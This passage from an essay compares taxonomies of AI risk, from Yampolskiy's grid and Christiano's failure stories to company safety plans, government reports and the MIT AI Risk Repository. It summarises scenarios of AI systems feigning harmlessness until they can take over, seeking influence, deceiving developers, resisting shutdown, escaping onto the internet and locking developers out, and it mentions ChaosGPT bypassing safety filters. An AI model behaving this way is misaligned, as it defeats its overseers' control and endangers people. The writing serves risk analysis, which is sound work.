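| Environment | People extract an unfriendly AI from an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
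| The system itself | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system discards its built-in friendliness, or pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

The cells differ greatly in how much concern they attract; few people, for example, worry about alien radio signals. Yampolskiy also concedes that the line between "before" and "after" blurs for a system that keeps improving itself. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the grid as the starting point for its own scheme.

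Yampolskiy thought the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He considered malevolent design the worst danger, because a malicious designer can deliberately include every other kind of defect. This is a good argument that such a system could be very harmful, but weaker evidence that anyone is likely to build one. Yampolskiy did cite military robots and cyber weapons as early examples.

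Yampolskiy's dismissal of rebellion is also narrower than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes systems that resist being shut down, kill people to protect themselves and feign good behaviour for years. Most readers would call this rebellion, but the paper divides these cases between the rows for mistakes and for the system itself. He mentions unemployment only as a mild danger.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sets out a larger grid of catastrophes that would cause human extinction or end civilisation. It sorts them by how powerful the AI is, which roughly indicates how much time is left to prepare, and by who acts, which shows where to aim prevention. "Narrow" AI is good at particular tasks. "Young" AI is slightly above human level and still has to fight for its survival. "Mature" AI has taken over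 the Earth. The table below gives some of the paper's examples, with a dash for each empty cell.

| Who acts | Narrow AI | Young AI | Mature AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by error | A wrong command to a robot army | – | – |
| People, to destroy | Swarms of killer drones | – | – |
| People who accept a risk for gain | Early use of untested AI | – | – |
| AI, through bugs | Self-improving ransomware | – | The ruling AI stops working |
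| AI with unrelated goals | – | It kills people to gain power | It makes paperclips |
| AI that misunderstands human values | – | – | It fills the universe with smiley faces |
| AI that serves malevolent people | – | A doomsday weapon for blackmail | An evil AI |
| Many agents together | Unemployment, an economy without humans | Robots replace humans | A cold war between two AIs |
| No agent | AI speeds up work on other weapons | Simulations without feelings replace humans | An "ignorant" AI |

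In Turchin's scheme, revolt is a stage in an AI's development. A young AI turns against its creators, remains confined for a time, then escapes and hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. In a comment on *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019), Turchin explained that his scheme classifies an AI's outward behaviour rather than the internal failure behind it. That list instead gives causes, from coding errors to the gradual loss of human influence through competition, and openly allows them to overlap.

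Turchin and Denkenberger say they will not discuss technological unemployment or the distortion of human values, but their grid includes unemployment in the row for many agents. This row covers cases where everyone may act rationally and the combined result is still bad, as in an arms race. They note that regulating any single agent would not prevent such outcomes.

For most accidents, though, they recommend concentrating on the main contributor. Their example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. They conclude that the AI needed to get better at recognising pedestrians.

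### The brake that engineers switched off

That diagnosis leaves out much of what went wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

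Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue that the terms "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step before the harm. If that step is a faulty system, the remedy seems to be better engineering, and if it is a malicious user, the remedy seems to be punishment or restricted access. Both remedies assume that changing one agent's behaviour would have made a large difference. Often it would not, because somebody else in the same position would have done much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

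Dafoe was another author of the malicious-use report, and the article covers much of what that report had set aside. It describes structural risk as running in two directions, since AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and the existing situation can lead people to build or use AI dangerously.

Their historical example of the first is the European railway system in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

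Nuclear deterrence is the main modern example of structural risk. A state deters attack because it could still retaliate after a first strike. If AI helped rivals track its submarines and missiles, the state might doubt that it could retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system fired a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They expect similar pressure in cyber conflict, where states may break into one another's networks in advance if AI favours attackers over defenders.

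They also mention monopolies, the erosion of privacy, and the replacement of workers when capital becomes cheaper than labour. This finally gave the economic part of the pharmacist's situation a place among AI risks, but their list does not include the loss of standing and dignity.

The Uber crash belongs to the second direction, in which competition leads people to take risks with AI. It is a slightly awkward example of structural risk, because a single engineer who refused to disable the brake might well have saved the victim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but argue that the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. Regulation and liability can reduce that pressure within a country. Countries have no common authority to reduce it between them, so an army may feel forced to adopt an unreliable autonomous weapon because it reacts faster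 than a human enemy.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a related criticism of the accident categories. It matches three of them to real cases and finds aspects of those cases that the categories don't adequately cover.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, describes structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk, and advises against treating structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. Competition can contribute to an accident, as at Uber, and pressure to publish research can give a propagandist access to a dangerous model. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, although one can still ask how much of a particular risk better incentives would remove.

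### A slow failure and a sudden one

Christiano (2019), who also co-wrote the cleaning-robot paper, told two stories of AI catastrophe in *What failure looks like*. He found them more realistic than a catastrophe that begins with one malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

The first is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count complaints more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and find the ones that lower the count. At first this might mean better policing, but eventually it means suppressing complaints, concealing failures and giving people a false sense of security. Companies pursue profit in the same way, and legislators pursue the appearance of solving problems.

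For a while people notice flawed measures and choose better ones. Then the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they give AI that job too, again with a measurable goal. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people vaguely feel that something is wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees. Humans gradually lose the ability to steer their society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

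The second story starts with training, which searches through many possible policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also perform well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, influence-seekers have a reason to seem nice.

These systems remain useful and apparently harmless until society could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some to misbehave, which worsens the disruption and sets off others. Christiano calls this going out with a bang. It could also happen quietly, for example if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

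*What failure looks like* does not estimate how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for worry is that many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match the intended goal, but this has the same weakness as the argument from random goals. Christiano acknowledged that training modifies successful systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default.

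The second story is an accident by the 2016 definition, although most people would call it a rebellion. The first also counts as an accident, because the systems have the wrong objectives, and Christiano presents both stories as results of failing to align AI. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* places the first among risks with structural causes, because competent people without bad intentions hand over control to keep up with their rivals. The structural description seems more informative, since correcting one police department's objective would hardly change the outcome. Gradual disempowerment in the pharmacist's country takes even less going wrong, because the AI systems there are honest.

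One of these scenarios can also lead to another, as when ordinary delegation becomes a loss of control. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees and imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion such systems. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

### What researchers considered likely in 2020

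Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, measured how much researchers agreed about such stories. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other".

The five scenarios were a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world, Christiano's two stories, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". These figures don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer to a separate question. The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

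The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. Of the respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. They also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%. Sixty-nine percent of respondents considered a sudden takeover by one system less likely than they had in their first year in the field, though they may simply have come to expect other disasters first. The survey therefore gives little support for treating either AI rebellion or abuse as the only serious danger.

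The survey can't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because every answer assumes that one has happened. The scenarios also overlap, as Clarke later acknowledged. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was wide enough to include a nuclear war that AI would have prevented if people had developed AI in time, and it isn't clear that respondents read the definition that way.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an earlier survey of about 550 people found that those in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at about 7%. Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who had chosen to work on the problem, and did so before ChatGPT was released.

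### Is a reckless choice an accident?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejects the usual division because he thinks both words misdescribe how AI would probably destroy humanity. "Misuse" suggests that someone wants that outcome, which almost nobody does, while "accident" suggests unforeseeable bad luck and so excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger expects somewhat selfish people to cause a disaster by accepting a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, under competition that rewards them for it. He considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

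Several readers denied that "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's later safety plan, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers for more care when the incentives push towards less.

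Both seem right about part of the problem. Changing the word for a risk doesn't settle who is responsible for it, because companies can blame "the race" for their own decisions, and governments can blame a careless company for a race they could have regulated.

A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* sets out the finer scale that the law uses. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might follow, not know when they should have, or have had no way of knowing. Only the last is an accident in Krueger's sense. The Uber engineers presumably belong in the middle, under recklessness or negligence, as would a laboratory that released a system after its own tests had shown signs of deception.

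Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a simpler distinction based on whether the people who switched on the AI wanted the result. He had found that newcomers keep assuming that warnings about extinction are about villains, even after many explanations. Yet he agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide the risk as a whole. For example, everyone could die in the crossfire of a war between two countries using obedient AI systems, even if neither country was a villain.

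The best reason to keep the words "accident" and "misuse" is that the two problems need different remedies. A commenter on Krueger's post gave the example of gun deaths, where better safety rules on film sets can stop actors from mistaking real guns for props, but preventing school shootings takes laws and security. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, but the point doesn't depend on the analogy. Checking customers' identities might keep the assassin from getting a robot, but it wouldn't stop a robot from hiding from the staff. Making robots more obedient might stop that, but it would also help the assassin.

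In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists safeguards against intentional harm that include customer checks, detection of malicious users, and better security for models. The safeguards listed for unintentional harm include clearer accountability and analysis of the causes of past failures. Competition can weaken all of these, because each takes time or money. Chin therefore treats intent as only one of seven questions to ask about a risk. Another is whether the harm follows a simple chain of causes or arises from a complex system, so a crash like Uber's can be both unintentional and structural.

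## 2023–2026: the risk lists of researchers, companies and governments

Most lists of AI risks since 2023 keep accident, misuse and structural risk in some form. Many also give AI rebellion its own heading, such as "rogue AI", "misalignment" or "loss of control", whereas older lists often included it under accidents. But the lists classify risks by different criteria, so a harm with its own heading in one list may be only an example in another, or missing.

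### Where a catastrophe starts

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophes by their source: a person's bad intentions ("malicious use"), competition between companies or countries ("AI race"), accidents in complex organisations ("organizational risks") or the AI system itself ("rogue AIs"). These categories resemble the four causes in Yampolskiy's earlier grid, but the scheme leaves out timing.

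*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* begins its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. AI could give such a group expertise it lacks. In a 2022 experiment, researchers took a system for designing drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. A cult would still have to make the substance and spread it.

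Malicious use also covers governments and companies that use AI to entrench their own power, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "top-down" misuse. The president who stays in office with the help of an obedient system is an example. AI could even keep his regime going after his death, when dictatorships are often vulnerable.

Limiting access to powerful AI to a few trusted people makes terrorism harder but dictatorship easier. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for a balance between restricting access and limiting state surveillance. This seems right, but it means that "reducing misuse" isn't a single aim, since a policy could reduce one kind of misuse while encouraging the other.

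The heading "rogue AIs" leaves out systems that people make dangerous on purpose. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and told it to destroy humanity. The agent, called ChaosGPT, collected information about nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan well enough to do more. Hendrycks and colleagues classify ChaosGPT as malicious use because a person chose its goal.

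Under rogue AI proper, they describe systems that push a flawed objective to extremes, systems whose goals drift as they adapt to new circumstances, and systems that seek power or deceive people to further their goals. The coding system whose goal was to get its changes deployed would belong here. They consider these problems more technical than the others.

Organisational risk is roughly the old category of accidents, but it focuses more on management than on the machine. Its examples are the Chernobyl and *Challenger* space shuttle disasters. A laboratory might leak a dangerous system, fail to stop a thief from stealing it, or silence employees who are worried about it. The Uber crash of 2018 would fit here or under the AI race, because competition had weakened the company's safety precautions.

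The pharmacist whom nobody needs any more belongs mainly under the AI race. Companies automate work to keep up with their rivals, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI. The permanent entrenchment of today's values, another kind of value loss, appears under malicious use, in the discussion of concentrated power. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI system trained in the 1960s might have preserved that decade's moral errors, and that many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong with them. This could happen without bad intentions, so the example fits poorly under malicious use.

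### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to society by asking who created the technology and what they expected it to do. They use a decision tree, a method that safety engineers use to make sure they haven't overlooked a type of failure. The tree asks up to five questions:

1. Is a single group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
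2. Did its creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, the type is "state weaponization", and otherwise "criminal weaponization".

Every question has a yes and a no branch, so every case falls into some category. Critch and Russell admit that this alone proves little. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case but would be useless.

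The most useful addition is probably willful indifference, which covers developers who knowingly accept a risk to everyone for profit or influence. David Krueger complained that "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe such people. In Critch and Russell's story, a company's automated testing system learns to attract users by making them cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but an outside audit finds nothing because nobody can understand the system well enough to prove it does harm.

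Critch and Russell's classification has no separate type for AI rebellion, because all five of its questions are about people. They discuss deception and self-preservation mainly under "worse than expected". A system that learns from its users' approval might trick them into thinking it is helpful, or create problems for them so that they need it more.

Suppose the coding system locks its developers out. If they had expected no substantial risk, the case is "worse than expected". If they had seen the warning signs and carried on because the product was making money, it is willful indifference, even though the system behaved the same way. This difference would matter to a court, but an engineer would learn little from it about preventing the next lockout. Using the tree also requires knowing what the creators expected, which outsiders often can't find out and companies have reasons to misreport.

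The president's coup fits state weaponization. The right category is less clear for a criminal who abuses a well-meaning company's product, because the tree's questions are about the creators' intentions and the criminal created nothing. An unexpected use of a research prototype counts as "bigger than expected", so some abuse would fall into that category.

Diffusion of responsibility covers harms that no single party causes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People managed to reverse that damage, but they can't in Critch and Russell's longer story about a "production web".

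Companies in the story first automate their managers, then almost all other jobs, because those that keep human workers can't match their rivals' speed and prices. Automated mines, factories, builders and freight companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from people. Their goals are a vague mixture of profit, size and status, learned by imitating human executives. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harmful, people depend on them too much to shut them down safely. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

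In this story, the pharmacist's experience comes early and hardly counts as a harm. Most workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments, sometimes enough to retire on, and life gets better in almost every country. The trouble starts later, when the companies threaten people's survival. A reader who thinks being unneeded is itself a loss would say the story went wrong well before then.

Another of their stories is closer to a loss of standing. A free program predicts from public information whether someone is likely to be arrested, and employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal, and the police, who use the same program, arrest more of them. The arrests make the predictions look accurate. Each employer may think its decision is reasonable, but the applicants suffer for what other people did.

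### Harmful goals in a superintelligence

Wang's *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* covers only superintelligence. In Wang's account, catastrophe results when the system has harmful goals, conceals its intentions and has a great deal of power. Malicious people may set the harmful goals, or the goals may turn out wrong despite good intentions.

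This treats abuse and rebellion as two causes of the same condition. A superintelligence that wants to kill people would be dangerous whether a terrorist gave it that aim or it developed the aim during training. Monitoring that exposes hidden intentions and security that stops the system from taking over computers, bank accounts or weapons could help in both cases, but alignment would help less against the terrorist.

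The scheme suits a single, very powerful system with a murderous goal, but it is a poor fit for the president, whose system may have no harmful goal except to obey him. Wang partly deals with this through separate measures for balancing power, which include dividing control over AI among many people and organisations. These measures target whoever holds power, so they don't depend on showing that the AI's goals are bad.

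Wang classifies unemployment and discrimination as "non-existential" risks, meaning that they don't affect humanity's survival. But a permanent loss of human influence could begin with unemployment, and it would count as existential under Bostrom's broader definition. Wang's two routes to catastrophe don't cover this case, because it could happen without any system having a harmful goal.

### What companies test for

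The Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues distinguishes risks by which actor, if any, has bad intentions, because a hostile user and a hostile model need different defences. If there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering may be enough, unless the cause is society's incentives rather than one system.

Suppose a patient in the pharmacist's hospital dies because an AI system recommended the wrong drug. If a nurse manipulated the system into recommending it in order to kill the patient, the death is a case of misuse. If nobody intended the death, the next step is to find out why the system recommended the drug. Perhaps it had learned in training to suggest whatever doctors approve most quickly, or perhaps the doctors had told one another about the patient's allergy but nobody had entered it in the digital record.

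Shah and colleagues would call the habit learned in training misalignment and the missing allergy information a mistake. The habit is an "intrinsic" reason, one already present in the system or its training. Even if the system cannot put the habit into words, researchers might detect it by training a small program, called a probe, on the system's internal activity. The missing allergy information is an "extrinsic" reason. Inspecting the system could not have revealed the allergy, because the system never received that information.

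An overseer who knew everything the system knew, and judged it correctly, could therefore rule out misalignment, but might still approve the fatal prescription because neither knew about the allergy. Nobody can yet inspect a large model this thoroughly. Some real cases would probably also be hard to classify, such as a system that had a hint of the allergy in its data but gave it too little weight.

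Misalignment in this sense includes biased loan scoring and flattery, such as praising an argument because the user says he likes it. Another example is a trading system that is rewarded for profit and penalized only when it is caught using inside information. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, so it would be misaligned without lying to anyone.

Shah and colleagues are most worried about "deceptive alignment", in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers didn't want and disempowers people to achieve it. They consider some of the conditions for this very likely, but are unsure how often training would produce undesirable long-term goals. In 2025, they had examples of systems learning the wrong goal, but none in which that goal was long-term.

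The plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues think ordinary testing makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone.

Shah and colleagues include the pharmacist's losses in their list of structural risks. AI may undermine people's sense of achievement by doing their work, draw them away from real relationships, and gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. Shah and colleagues describe these losses more directly than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they aren't sure that all of them count as severe harm, and they leave the solutions to future work.

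They do suggest that better alignment would help governments hold AI systems to rules that are hard to state precisely. For instance, a law might require AI systems to leave certain decisions to people, and an aligned system would respect the spirit of that law. This could help the pharmacist's council if someone passed the law. The systems in her country already behave well, so the obstacle is a lack of political will.

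The structural list also includes entrenched dictatorship, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as malicious use. Both classifications make sense. A dictator abuses AI intentionally, but his regime's survival may depend on surveillance and institutions that would outlast him. A company that considered only risks classed as "misuse" might miss the problem, especially if the dictator was its customer.

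Other companies use shorter lists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has two major categories, malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. Meta's policy concentrates on failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems, and one of its warning signs is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. xAI's categories cover the coding system but not the pharmacist, and they cover the president only if "malicious" includes a paying customer who is a head of state.

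This is partly because companies look for dangerous capabilities. According to Chin, the safety frameworks of leading developers generally assess whether a model has abilities that could precede a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, names three areas of current consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. A tester can check whether a model finds security holes. But the pharmacist became superfluous because the AI was good at pharmacy, so a test for that ability would treat the product's success as a warning sign.

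Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also starts from capabilities in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This image illustrates all three harms. A ruler could use the AIs against his own citizens, the AIs could refuse to obey anyone, or they could do all the useful work and leave people with nothing to contribute.

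Amodei wants limited rules for now, and much stronger action only if there is evidence of imminent, concrete danger and people understand it well enough to write rules for it. This standard is reasonable for a biological weapon or a system that resists shutdown, but harder to apply to a slow loss of human influence, which might never look imminent. The people who would have to act may no longer have much say by the time the evidence is strong.

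### Governments and the word "systemic"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of very capable AI, whether or not any one system fails.

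AI rebellion appears under malfunctions, as "loss of control", next to reliability problems such as made-up facts and faulty computer code. Both are unintended, which justifies the shared heading, but the grouping is slightly odd. A chatbot that invents a legal case is doing its job badly, whereas a system that hides its goals and escapes may be working competently, but not towards what its developers wanted. Greater competence would therefore probably reduce the reliability problems but could make loss of control worse.

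The categories stayed the same between editions, but their contents changed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the 2025 edition, records that the edition treated bias as a malfunction and included privacy, copyright, environmental damage and market concentration among the systemic risks. The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. Its two systemic risks are effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

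This brings the 2026 report closer to the pharmacist and further from people whom software treats unfairly. The 2025 edition had a place for an applicant who loses a loan because of a biased model, but the 2026 edition has no obvious one. It adds a heading on autonomy, which covers people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers without enough checking. They also note that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

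Autonomy is probably the closest heading to dignity in any of these lists, but the two aren't the same. The pharmacist can still think clearly and decide how to live. She has lost a role in which her decisions matter to anyone else. The report's labour heading covers jobs and wages, and she still has a title and an income, so neither heading quite fits her case.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" in another sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that it applies the word to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A terrorist attack carried out with one model could therefore count as a systemic risk under the Act but as malicious use in the international report.

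The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks and sets out how developers should manage them. Chin summarises them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most of the list is about abuse. Manipulation could also affect people's dignity if it means treating them as things to steer, but the list does not include unemployment or the loss of a useful role.

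The criteria behind the Code may help to explain this. According to Chin, they include whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, develops fast, cascades and is hard to reverse. The pharmacist's decline could have a significant impact and be very hard to reverse, but it isn't fast. A cyberattack meets the speed criterion even if a country can recover from it within a week.

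Chin mentions a US government framework that describes the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system instead of listing types of risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in the version Chin summarises, first separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. It divides the inherent risks into those from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems, and the risks in use into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

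These Chinese headings mostly describe where a problem arises or what it affects, regardless of anyone's intentions. A faked video might count as a cognitive risk whether a foreign agent or a careless prankster made it. Harms to people's judgement and standing fit better under "cognitive" and "ethical" than under any of the EU's four headings. But the Chinese headings don't show which harms the police should deal with and which call for better engineering.

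Some international proposals start from capabilities that AI should not have, or should have only with strict safeguards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that campaigns for such "red lines" name unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. This list mixes abuse with rebellion. That may not matter for setting limits on capabilities, because an AI system that can hack into a power station is dangerous whether a criminal asks it to or it decides to do so itself.

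### A Chinese warning about escape

Researchers at Anthropic warned that more powerful AI models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The warnings drew attention in China, where officials had taken loss of control seriously for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

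In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan presents this as more alarming than the dangers described just before it.

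Those dangers are mostly abuse of AI. Qing Yuan describes forged recordings of politicians, altered historical footage, and AI-driven attacks on the water and electricity systems of several cities in 2026. Military AI is a separate worry. It gives commanders less time to decide, and an algorithm's error could escalate a conflict. The essay classes all of these, along with the escape of AI, as risks that cross borders, because it is about why no country can govern AI alone.

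The essay also describes a loss of influence, but by countries. Citing World Bank figures, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Most developing countries therefore have little influence over the rules and must adapt to standards set by others. Risk lists written around individual users and systems tend to miss this loss of standing. However, a country's citizens could still lose influence at home even if their government took part in every negotiation.

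### Why dignity rarely has its own heading

The table shows where each list puts the three harms. The last column combines the ways people can lose their worth, standing or say.

| List | What it asks | Abuse | AI rebellion | Loss of worth, standing or say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Where does the catastrophe start? | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Unemployment and dependence under AI race; entrenched power and values under malicious use |
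| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and what did they expect? | Mostly criminal or state weaponization | No type of its own; often "worse than expected" | Mostly diffusion of responsibility |
| Wang | How does a superintelligence get harmful goals? | Malicious people set them | They go wrong despite good intentions | Unemployment and discrimination are "non-existential" |
| Shah and colleagues | Who, if anyone, has bad intentions? | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks, which the plan sets aside |
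| xAI, as Chin and colleagues report | Does the threat come from a user or the system? | Malicious use | Loss of control | No category |
| Bengio and colleagues | Is the harm intended, a failure, or an effect of wide use? | Malicious use | Loss of control, under malfunctions | Labour market and human autonomy, under systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice, as Chin summarises it | Which large-scale harms could a general-purpose model cause? | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control | Manipulation, at most |
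| Qing Yuan | What makes AI hard for one country to govern? | Cross-border safety risks | Cross-border safety risks | Poorer countries' lack of influence |

The usual explanation for the last column is that most lists sort risks by cause, while loss of dignity is an effect. For example, a computer might reject a woman's welfare claim without a hearing. This would be misuse if an official had used the software to punish her for her politics, misalignment if the system had learned to reject difficult cases, a mistake if it had lacked a document, and a structural risk if every welfare office had abolished hearings to save money. Her loss of dignity would be the same in each case, so a heading for dignity would overlap with all the others.

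This can't be the whole explanation, because loss of control is also an outcome, and it has its own heading in several of these lists. A terrorist could cause it by releasing a dangerous system, a company by training one badly, or a society by gradually handing over its decisions. Researchers, companies and governments are evidently willing to name an outcome when it seems important enough and they have some idea how to watch for it.

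Loss of control is easier to include on a risk list than loss of dignity. It could kill everyone, so it passes any test of severity, and engineers can look for warning signs such as deception or a model's attempts to copy itself. Loss of dignity is often slow and spread over many small decisions, and a company can't measure it by examining a model. Even if a company found that its product made people feel useless, it would have little reason to sell less of it.

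Dignity is also harder to agree on. Qing Yuan writes that Western countries take the individual as the starting point of value, while developing countries see individual and public interests as inseparable and put more weight on the right to develop. This is a broad generalisation, and it suits governments that restrict individual rights. Still, such disagreements make international rules harder to write. Governments would probably have to settle some of these disagreements before agreeing on which uses of AI deny people their dignity, but they can list biological weapons as a risk without doing so.

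## 2024–2026: comparing the lists and coding risks by cause

By 2024 there were so many lists of AI risks that researchers began to catalogue them. The largest catalogue is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his colleagues released in August 2024. It held over 1,600 risks from 65 documents in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository*, the paper that describes the database, covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

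Slattery's team wanted a common vocabulary because the lists often use the same word for different things. "Privacy" may mean that a chatbot doesn't leak medical records from its training data, or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

### Building the database

In April 2024 the team searched for English-language documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The search, together with references, citations and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts while a program used their decisions to choose which records to show them next. Their rules for stopping included reaching 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they left 9,343 records unread. Because of a bug, they nearly missed one of four key papers they already knew about, but they found it within two records after switching to a different model.

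The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. People later recommended another 122, and 31 of those qualified. The team excluded documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk. It also excluded documents that were not in English, so an essay like Qing Yuan's in *Qiushi* could not have entered the database.

The coders copied each risk as its authors had described it and tried not to guess what they meant. They then sorted the risks by cause and by type of harm. For the causes, they started from Yampolskiy's grid, tried it on the data and changed whatever didn't work. They dropped his separate row for the environment, so a cosmic ray that flips a bit would now count as "other".

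The finished causal scheme has three parts, and 1,480 of the risks came with enough detail to code.

| Part | Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the harm? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
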